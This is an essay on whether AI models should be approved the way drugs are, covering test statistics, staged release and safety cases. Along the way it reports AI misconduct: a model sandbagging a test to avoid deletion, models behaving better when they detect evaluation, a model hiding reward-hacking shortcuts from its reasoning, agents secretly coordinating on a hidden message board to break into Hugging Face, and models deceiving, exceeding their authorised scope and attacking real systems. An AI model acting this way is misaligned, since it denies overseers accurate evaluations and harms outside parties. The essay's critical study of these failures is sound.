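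AI developers have an advantage over drug makers because running a test costs much less than enrolling a patient in a trial. A computer can easily put 30 million short questions to a model. Checking the answers is harder. If the checking software wrongly flags one in 10,000 answers, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms, and someone will have to separate them from the few real failures. Agents that carry out long tasks are even harder to test. Thirty million one-hour tasks would keep 10,000 copies of an agent busy for about four months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

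A better approach is to concentrate tests on the cases where failure is most likely. If a fault that occurs once in 10 million uses overall is 1,000 times more common in one kind of request, it occurs there once in 10,000 uses, and 100,000 tests of that kind should reveal it about ten times. Red-teaming is valuable largely for this reason, but it requires testers to suspect the right kind of request.

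A determined attacker might need only an afternoon to find a weakness that ordinary users would meet once in ten million uses. If the attacker then published it, anyone could cause the failure at will.

### Copies of a model fail together

These calculations assume that each use is independent of the others. That is usually a fair assumption for patients, because they differ in age, genes and other illnesses, and one person's reaction to a drug seldom causes another's. Exceptions include a contaminated batch that harms everyone who receives it, which is one reason manufacturers test every batch.

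Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, as though every patient had the same body. A request that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too, although developers usually allow some randomness in a model's choice of words.

Many similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose 100,000 tests consist of 1,000 situations, each worded in 100 ways. If all the wordings of a situation pass or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 1,000 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000. In practice, the effective number of tests will be somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000, but it is hard to say where.

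Shared faults across copies of an AI system also change the pattern of harm. An average of 100 failures might mean 100 isolated incidents, or a 99 per cent chance of no failures and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000. The second pattern could arise if a news event, or text on a popular website, triggered the same fault in every copy. A hospital can probably catch one bad answer about insulin, but it would have far more trouble if every doctor's AI assistant started making the same mistake on the same morning.

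One benefit of identical copies of an AI system is that engineers who have a record of a failure can often reproduce it. One repair can then fix every copy that the developer controls, whereas no single repair can remove an allergy from every patient.

### Models that recognise tests

Patients in a drug trial may behave differently because they are being observed. Campaigners made this complaint about the human insulin trials, where patients saw doctors more often and took more care. The insulin itself works the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system may behave differently when it is tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) compares this to the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to detect an emissions test and temporarily pollute less. Even if no engineer programmed it to, an AI system might behave well only during tests,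 or it might deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights are public. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones. This shows that the model's internal activity contains information that distinguishes the two, but not that the model acts on it.

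In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about which kind each transcript was. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

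Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what models notice spontaneously, because models that answer correctly when asked might never consider the question otherwise. The models also seem biased towards identifying conversations as tests. In a separate experiment, six of them labelled real conversations as tests about half the time. Every model also judged conversations written by Claude to be more realistic than those written by Claude's competitors, so the scores depend on writing style as well as the situation.

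For a regulator, the more important question is whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The sentence cut cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. The result is still troubling because the change appeared between one version and the next. A low cheating rate for such a model could mean either that it is honest or that it noticed the test.

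Models can also underperform on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave to OpenAI's o3 in 2025. A hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. Because the researchers had planted a motive, the result shows that a model can underperform on purpose but is little evidence of how often this happens.

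Recognising a test may make a model look safer, but Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse if it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Either way, the tester isn't measuring how the model behaves in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

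Drug researchers deal with a similar problem by blinding their trials. To blind an AI model, testers would have to make the test look just like real use. That gets harder as models get better at spotting small clues that they are being tested. Some situations are also hard to fake, such as control of a power station, and testers can't easily give a model real control of one.

### What a model leaves out of its reasoning

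Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can read it for signs that a model has noticed the test or is taking a shortcut. This helps only if the writing reflects what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google made this evidence less reliable in one training run. Google penalised the model for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, but mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

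Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report, which found that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning alone would have wrongly concluded that it had reduced the problem.

Together, the figures suggest that hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were hidden, and by the end there would be 126, with about 46 hidden. The estimate is rough because signs in the solutions are an imperfect way to count shortcuts.

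The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the grading excluded the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A regulator that saw only the final test results could not have spotted this. It would have needed to know how Google trained the model, much as the FDA needed to know how Lilly made its insulin before it could decide which impurities to look for.

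### Novices in a laboratory

An AI system may also do well on a test but poorly in real use. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, warn in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that real health questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets. Medical exams show whether a model retains basic knowledge, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a worried person will describe the right symptoms, understand the answer and act on it.

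One remedy is to study people using the system, as Lilly studied patients using insulin. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this for one of the most feared uses of AI, help with making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

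The primary endpoint was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The result was surprising because models like these had outperformed experts on written biology tests, and experts and skilled forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

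Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. The groups were similar at the start, so a clear difference at the end could be attributed to AI. But there were only nine completions, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

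Some results suggested that AI helped. In growing cells, one of the three central tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

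The participants and models also differed from the ones people worry about, and randomisation can't correct for that. The volunteers were mostly students with no wish to hurt anyone, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Someone more skilled or determined might get much more out of a model. The models date from mid-2025, and two new ones arrived during the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. An average over ordinary people is also the wrong measure for a harm like this, since a single success by the wrong person could be enough to cause it.

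The trial still gives regulators reason to be cautious about written tests, which may exaggerate danger as well as miss it. A regulator who looked only at the test scores might have blocked a model that gave novices little practical help.

### When the setting changes

Even a large trial with a clear result shows only what happened where researchers ran it. The effects of a product such as an AI tutor could depend heavily on the setting. Hong and colleagues note that randomised trials have also measured AI's effects on education, software development and political persuasion, often with results that tests on a computer alone would not have suggested.

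Suppose a developer runs two randomised trials of the same AI tutor. In the first, primary school pupils use it with their teachers leading, and their maths scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 62nd percentile. In the second, university students use it on their own, and their grades fall by the same amount, enough to move an average student to about the 38th percentile.

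Randomisation would give good reason to think the tutor caused both effects. It wouldn't show why the trials disagreed, because they differed in too many ways at once, including the students' ages, the role of teachers and the measure of success. Perhaps supervised practice helps children, while university students rely on the tutor instead of working through problems themselves. Testing this would require a trial that varied only the supervision.

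A regulator with only the school trial would have strong evidence of benefit and no warning of the harm at the university. Lilly had less of this problem because insulin lowers blood sugar in much the same way in London and Detroit, even if patients' diets and doctors differ. An AI tutor's effects are likely to depend heavily on how people use it, so a regulator would probably need to require trials in several settings or approve the tutor only for the setting the developer had tested.

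### Safety cases

Supporters of approval can reply that a regulator needn't rely on any one test. A developer could submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Engineers already write such cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) shows what a written argument about an AI system's risks might look like. Anthropic broke its argument into claims, including that its model was weak at deception in complex tasks and that it had no consistent dangerous goals. It described its tests under these claims and considered whether deception by the model could have distorted the results. Anthropic also acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its attempts to draw out the model's abilities, a weakness that readers would have had to discover for themselves if given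 only a table of scores.

Some safety cases try not to depend on whether a model is behaving honestly. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested two abilities a model would need in order to scheme, meaning to knowingly pursue a hidden goal: working out its own circumstances and getting around oversight. They argue that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, whatever its goals. A model might fail on purpose (sandbagging), but doing so convincingly would require much the same abilities. The argument is good for weak models but stops working once models pass the tests, and the evidence on test recognition suggests that models are getting better at working out their circumstances.

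A safety case can also make weak evidence look strong by accumulating it. Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses a dangerous model one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if they all depend on the model not noticing that it is under test, they may fail together, and the true figure could be close to one in ten. The reviewer's main job would be to look for shared weaknesses like this. Li and colleagues make the related recommendation that developers report, alongside the results of each test, how easily models can recognise it.

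### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could play the part that laboratory chemistry played for Humulin, because it might supply evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason.

The methods have already helped researchers study test recognition. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing a model's internal signals associated with being tested also changed its safety-related behaviour. A developer could weaken those signals before release and check whether the model still behaves well. If it doesn't, the ordinary test results were too optimistic. Continued good behaviour would be somewhat reassuring, though the researchers may have missed some of the relevant signals.

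Chemists could work out the whole structure of insulin, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell noted that researchers often used interpretability methods on small models, and considered it an open question how much the methods could reveal about large ones. Li and colleagues mention that outsiders also can't look inside frontier models whose developers keep the weights private. A regulator with the power to demand access could reasonably accept interpretability results as supporting evidence, but it would be hard to justify an approval based on them.

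The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Testers can also make their tests more realistic. One method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages, so they recommend starting from conversations with a model in the same family as the new one. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest silent trials for health products, in which the system works on live cases but nobody acts on its answers. Because the cases are real, the model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and the questions are ones people actually ask. A silent trial still can't show what doctors and patients would do with the answers, which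 testers can learn only by letting them use the system.

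## Releasing AI systems in stages

Letting people use an AI system exposes them to any problems the tests missed. Lilly limited a similar risk by giving its insulin to a few healthy men before patients took it. AI developers could likewise start with a few users and add more as the evidence improved.

If people use a system 10,000 times without a serious failure, then by the rule of three its rate of serious failure is probably below 3 in 10,000. A developer that next allows another 100,000 uses should expect no more than about 30 serious failures, and can stop after the first few, whereas going straight to a billion uses risks as many as 300,000 failures.

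The benefit of releasing a system in stages depends on how quickly somebody notices a problem. If the system handles a million requests a day and fails in 3 of every 10,000, a problem that goes unnoticed for a week will cause about 2,100 failures. Widening access in steps protects people only if the harm stays small while the developer is looking for it and the developer can then withdraw the system.

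### From first plans to release

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, describes how a regulator could approve a frontier model in stages. It proposes a Federal AI Administration, perhaps inside the Department of Energy, and divides a model's life into five phases. The developer would need the agency's agreement to move from each phase to the next.

1. **Ideation.** The developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computation it intends to use. A model that needs more than 10²⁶ calculations enters the process. The agency can also bring in a slightly smaller model, or one with an unusual design.
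2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. Its application describes the design and the training data, gives a timetable, and predicts how capable the model will be at several checkpoints. It also covers safety measures and the security of the data centres. A board of independent experts and senior agency officials checks all this before the agency grants permission.
3. **Training.** The developer tests the model at each checkpoint, and the agency compares the results with the predictions. Meanwhile, the agency leads the writing of the requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to meet them. The phase ends when the agency has verified the requirements, the plan and the final model.
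4. **Showing compliance.** The developer runs the experiments. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and can add tests of its own. If the board is satisfied, the developer receives a deployment card stating where and how it may release the model.
5. **After release.** The developer and the agency retest the model as new techniques appear. The developer reports incidents, and the agency inspects its sites. The agency can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the approval.

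The predictions in the second phase give the agency a reason to stop training early. If a model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training, and the developer expects it to improve much more, the board can halt the run. Developers also have a reason to predict accurately, because guessing too high means paying for security they don't need and guessing too low risks a pause. The weakness is that the agency may accept wide margins of error for novel models, which are the most likely to produce surprises.

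The timetable is also sensible. Drug sponsors can wait up to 30 days for the FDA to review a planned trial, and they need the results of one phase to design the next. Training a frontier model takes several months, so the AI regulator could set the release requirements during that time and add little delay.

Writing those requirements would be much harder. One American rule for aircraft says that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, which an engineer can check with a stopwatch. Nobody can yet write an equally precise rule against deceiving users. *Certified Safe* rates both writing the requirements and testing them as "deep" challenges, meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on them. It gives the same rating to the problem that a fixed computation threshold would miss more and more capable models as training methods improved.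 On one widely used test, a model from late 2023 with 7 billion weights beat the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

The plan also differs from drug trials in that its stages control how a developer builds and tests a model, but not how many people use it. After the fourth phase, a model could go from a few hundred testers to the whole public in a day. The agency could avoid this by issuing a narrow deployment card first, since the requirements already depend on where the developer plans to use the model.

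### Widening access

Gradual exposure is more prominent in proposals for medical AI. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers finish testing a health product with silent trials, clinical pilots or staged rollouts. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes four phases for AI tools in hospitals. The hospital first validates each tool separately. It then runs the tools silently and records how often they disagree with doctors. Third, it conducts a study in which doctors see the recommendations but make the final decisions. Finally, it monitors the tools, with triggers set in advance for suspending or retiring them.

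Xu and colleagues insist that success in one phase doesn't automatically justify the next. Each step needs criteria written beforehand, a named person responsible, and a way to go back. They describe a design for osteoporosis care and not a working system, so nobody knows yet how well it would run. But the principle is the one drug trials follow, and a version for frontier models might look like this:

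| Drug stage | AI stage | Condition for entry | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Isolated laboratory tests | The regulator has accepted the test plan, and an outsider has checked that the test environment has no route to the internet | The model reaches anything outside the environment, or shows a dangerous ability that the planned security can't handle |
| Phase 1, in a few volunteers | Outside testers with controlled access | The developer has finished the laboratory tests and disclosed the bad results as well as the good | Testers defeat the safeguards against a severe harm, or catch the model hiding what it did |
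| Phases 2 and 3, in patients | A limited number of users, with a comparison group where possible | The developer has repaired and retested the safeguards, and can switch the system off within hours | One severe harm, or more failures than a limit set in advance |
| Approval and post-market surveillance | Monitored wide release | The regulator judges that the benefits seen so far justify the remaining risk | Failures exceed the limit, or a new kind of severe harm appears; the system returns to an earlier stage |

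Each stage needs numerical stopping rules before it begins, because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

Limited release is a good way to find accidents but a poor way to find deliberate misuse. Suppose one user in a million would try to get help with a biological attack. The chance that a group of 10,000 users includes such a person is about 1 per cent, and lower still if the developer chooses the users. Testing a drug on 10,000 patients can reveal a good deal about its common side effects, but watching that many well-behaved users reveals almost nothing about what a terrorist could do with a model. A regulator would still have to rely on the outside testers to learn that.

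### Driverless cars in California

Driverless cars in California already go through stages like these. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel, a second for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third for deployment, which lets a company offer its cars to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own series of permits.

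During testing, companies must report each year how many miles their cars drove and how often the driver had to take over. Takeovers are not a very good surrogate endpoint, because a cautious driver takes over more often than a careless one and a company can lower its figure by testing on easy roads. The figures are more useful to engineers deciding what to fix than to anyone comparing companies.

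The state can also send a company back a stage. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but left in place its permit to test with a driver at the wheel. It also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. For a stopping rule to be of much use, the regulator needs a source of information about incidents other than the company itself.

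Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has since gathered much more evidence. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Luck can't explain a difference that large. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo's cars had about 180. Chance might change that count by about 26 in either direction, so the true reduction would probably be between 79 and 85 per cent. The choice of comparison is a bigger worry, because Waymo did the analysis itself and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable and how many minor injuries they fail to report. Those problems could change the figure by a fair amount, but they would have to be enormous to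 reverse the result.

There is much less evidence on deaths. A little more than one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so there would have been about three deaths if average drivers had covered Waymo's distance. Even zero deaths would barely count as good evidence that the cars were less deadly.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

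The ban is compatible with the 82 per cent figure. An average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving. If a car encounters a closed freeway once in a million miles, the record contains only about 270 such encounters, and a car that handles them badly can still have an excellent average. The state also acted before anyone was injured, and it withdrew permission for only one use.

### Why miles make this easier

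Regulators can judge driverless cars this way largely because they can count miles. Miles differ, but analysts can sort them by road and city. Human drivers use the same roads, so regulators can compare the cars with them. Crashes are also hard to miss, and the police or an insurer usually has a record of them. When something goes wrong, the company can keep its cars off the road.

A unit like this is hard to find for a frontier model. A million requests for recipes provide no evidence about how a model will handle one request for help with a virus, and an agent may take thousands of actions in response to a single request. Most uses also have no known human failure rate for comparison. For instance, nobody knows how often human assistants exceed their instructions.

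Staged release is most convincing for narrow products where someone can count the uses, recognise the failures and tell how well people do the same job. A hospital, for example, could count the answers its assistant gives about insulin and compare them with doctors' answers to the same questions.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A frontier developer can also decide not to release a model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the new model was expected to handle more tasks without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. It "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

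Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had been too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to 凤凰网, Jain also said the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks. Persistence makes both faults worse, because a model that keeps going has more chances to exceed its permissions and more actions to leave out of its report.

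OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is evidence that a developer can apply a stopping rule even to its own disadvantage. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision, noting that the news came a day before its annual developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But Jackson objects to leaving such decisions to companies, since a competitor under the same pressure might decide differently.

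It is also unclear how strict OpenAI's standard was. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. According to Jackson, that model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. The institute may have shared its findings with OpenAI earlier, but the public learned of them several weeks after the launch. If outside testing had been a stage with its own stopping rule, somebody would have had to decide, before ordinary users got the model, whether these results were acceptable.

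OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. This is reasonable. A drug company might likewise reformulate a promising drug that failed a trial. *Certified Safe* would require the developer to repeat a large sample of the earlier tests after any such change to the model.

### Before release

Unlike a drug company, which gains little by giving its staff an unapproved drug, an AI developer can gain a lot from an unreleased model by using it to write code and do research. A rule that applies only at release could encourage a developer to keep its best model for internal use.

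OpenAI treated its Astra model as dangerous before any customer had it, which suggests that internal use needs its own safeguards. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the upcoming model had "critical" cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

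That month OpenAI also explained more about how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for each other on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI said that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". It paused training for two weeks and widened the monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that closely watching agents' logs was basic practice.

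Requiring a regulator's approval before sale would not have prevented this. The approval that *Certified Safe* would require before training might have helped, since the developer would have had to show its monitoring plan first. But *Certified Safe* also rates secret internal use as one of its hardest problems, because a company could copy a model as soon as the supervised training ended and start using the copy. The proposal relies partly on whistleblowers and cites a Volkswagen employee who defied supervisors to tell regulators about the company's emissions cheating. That precedent is somewhat discouraging, because by then the software was in 11 million vehicles.

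Even a checkpoint saved halfway through training may be worth stealing, so *Certified Safe* would let developers train the most capable models only in data centres secure enough to resist the attackers likely to want them. Employee accounts with access to the weights would have to meet the same standard. A thief gets full access at once, without going through the later stages of release, and can remove the safeguards. The evidence that those safeguards work then no longer applies.

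### Tests that reached real systems

Even the first stage, isolated testing, can harm outsiders if the isolation fails. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet.

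The models had instructions to attack targets in what Anthropic told them was an offline simulation. They ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

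The false instructions alone don't seem to explain the attacks. Anthropic later altered the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It notes that the models stayed within their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and didn't hide what they did. These points are fair, but they come from the company whose models did the damage.

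A second set of incidents involved more ordinary tasks. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, writes that Claude submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions, both in tests and in the company's own use of the model. In most cases it got around a restriction when it should have stopped.

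In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, and the known facts support that. The delay is more worrying than the tip, because a stopping rule can't work until somebody notices the event that should trigger it. In two months, an agent in wide use could repeat a mistake many thousands of times.

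### Realistic or contained

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the immediate danger but makes the tests less like real use. A model that behaves well on a dozen imitation websites may behave differently on the open web, with its broken forms, odd restrictions and hostile text. It may also detect that the sites are imitations. In the British institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the results concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

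Developers could test a model with partial internet access by letting it read live pages but intercepting anything it tries to send, recording the attempt and returning a convincing reply. This would have stopped the false tip and still revealed that Claude was willing to submit it. However, a skilled model can attack some websites just by requesting a page, and the fake replies become less convincing the longer a task continues. A person could also approve each outgoing action, though this would be slow, and people tend to stop reading what they approve.

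The best compromise probably depends on the test. When a developer removes a model's safeguards and tells it to attack something, the environment should be sealed and an outsider should check that it is, even if this makes the test less realistic. A limited live connection is easier to justify when testing whether a model with its safeguards on can book a train ticket without breaking a website's rules. Lilly made a similar compromise by giving volunteers real insulin, because nothing else would have shown how their bodies responded, but in small doses and with doctors watching.

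### People who never agreed to take part

The men who took the first injections of Lilly's insulin were volunteers. In American drug trials, investigators must normally explain the foreseeable risks and alternatives to each participant, who can refuse or leave at any time. An ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve the trial beforehand. The FDA requires the board to have at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The board weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits, and it can suspend a trial.

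The Philadelphia police, Hugging Face and the company whose website Claude attacked had no such choice. Even if every user of an AI agent signs a consent form, the agent may harm someone who has never heard of it. Notifying people afterwards is a poor substitute for consent, and it isn't always prompt. The Next Web reports that Anthropic notified everyone affected by its cybersecurity incidents. Jackson writes that OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data and that the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks.

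Pedestrians in San Francisco did not individually consent to share the road with driverless cars. The state in effect decided for them, through a public agency that sets conditions, requires insurance and can withdraw its permission. People can challenge that decision through politics or the courts, unlike a decision that a company makes in private.

Medical research offers a partial precedent for exposing people to risk without their consent. Since 1996 the FDA has allowed some trials of emergency treatments without consent, since an unconscious patient can't give it. Investigators must first consult the communities where the trial will take place and announce it publicly. The treatment must also offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. The comparison with AI fails on this last requirement, because a bystander usually gains nothing from a company's test. The committee that reviewed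 Lilly's larger fermentation tanks is perhaps a closer model. It considered what might escape and harm people outside, and by then some of its members were not scientists.

An AI developer could set up a similar board for tests that might affect outsiders. The board would need to see each test plan in advance, include people who don't depend on the developer, and have the power to stop the test. It couldn't get consent from everyone on the internet, but it could ask why a test needed a live connection and who would notice if something went wrong.

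### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. This lets researchers look inside the model and means users don't depend on one company. But no stopping rule can work after publication, so the last column of the table of stages no longer applies.

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model to do more safety tests. Sam Altman said that once the weights are out "they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the project, as saying "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI published two open-weight models the following month.

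A drug regulator that makes a mistake can take the drug off the market, and most of the remaining stock will expire. Published model weights can't be recalled, and later improvements in tools or fine-tuning can make the same file more dangerous than it was when the regulator approved it. A developer could reduce the risk by first offering the model through its own service, where it can watch for problems and switch the model off. This would reveal many accidents but would be less informative about misuse, because people who download the weights can remove safeguards that users of the service can't.

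Publishing the weights should therefore be a separate stage with a stricter entry condition. *Certified Safe* suggests that testers use whatever methods people will have after release, which for open weights includes further training. The developer would have to fine-tune copies of the model to remove its refusals, give them the best available tools, and test how much harm they could do. If the altered copies were too dangerous, the original's good behaviour during a limited release would not justify publishing the weights.

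## The costs of delay and of wrongful approval

Each stage of testing lengthens the time people go without the product. The fifth premise of the argument for approving AI the way drugs are approved is that the errors approval prevents would do more harm than this delay.

A regulator can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets a harmful or useless product onto the market, and a false rejection keeps out a beneficial one. Delaying a beneficial product is a temporary false rejection. With a given amount of evidence, making one error less often means making the other more often. A regulator that rejected every drug would never approve a bad one, but people would die of diseases that some of those drugs could have cured. More evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it adds delay.

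### Why regulators fear false approvals more

People harmed by an approved drug are easier to find than people harmed by the lack of one. Seidman (1977) points out in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that grieving families can testify to Congress and blame a particular decision. Someone who dies because a drug arrived two years late may never have heard of it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held more hearings criticising approvals than he could count, but that the agency was "unable to find one instance" of a hearing about its failure to approve a drug. The supervisor who wanted to hold up Humulin for fear of seeming to rush was responding to the same incentive.

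One cautious person can have a large effect. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official who distrusted drug companies had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972.

Officials also faced pressure to approve. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that the industry pushed the FDA 1,000 times harder than consumer groups did. The figure is rhetorical, but companies deal with reviewers constantly, while most patients never meet one. Schmidt's remark is good evidence that officials had a reason to delay, but it doesn't show that this reason usually prevailed.

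### The drug lag

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an attempt to weigh the harm of delay against the harm of wrongful approval. By his count, American companies introduced an average of about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, after Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness.

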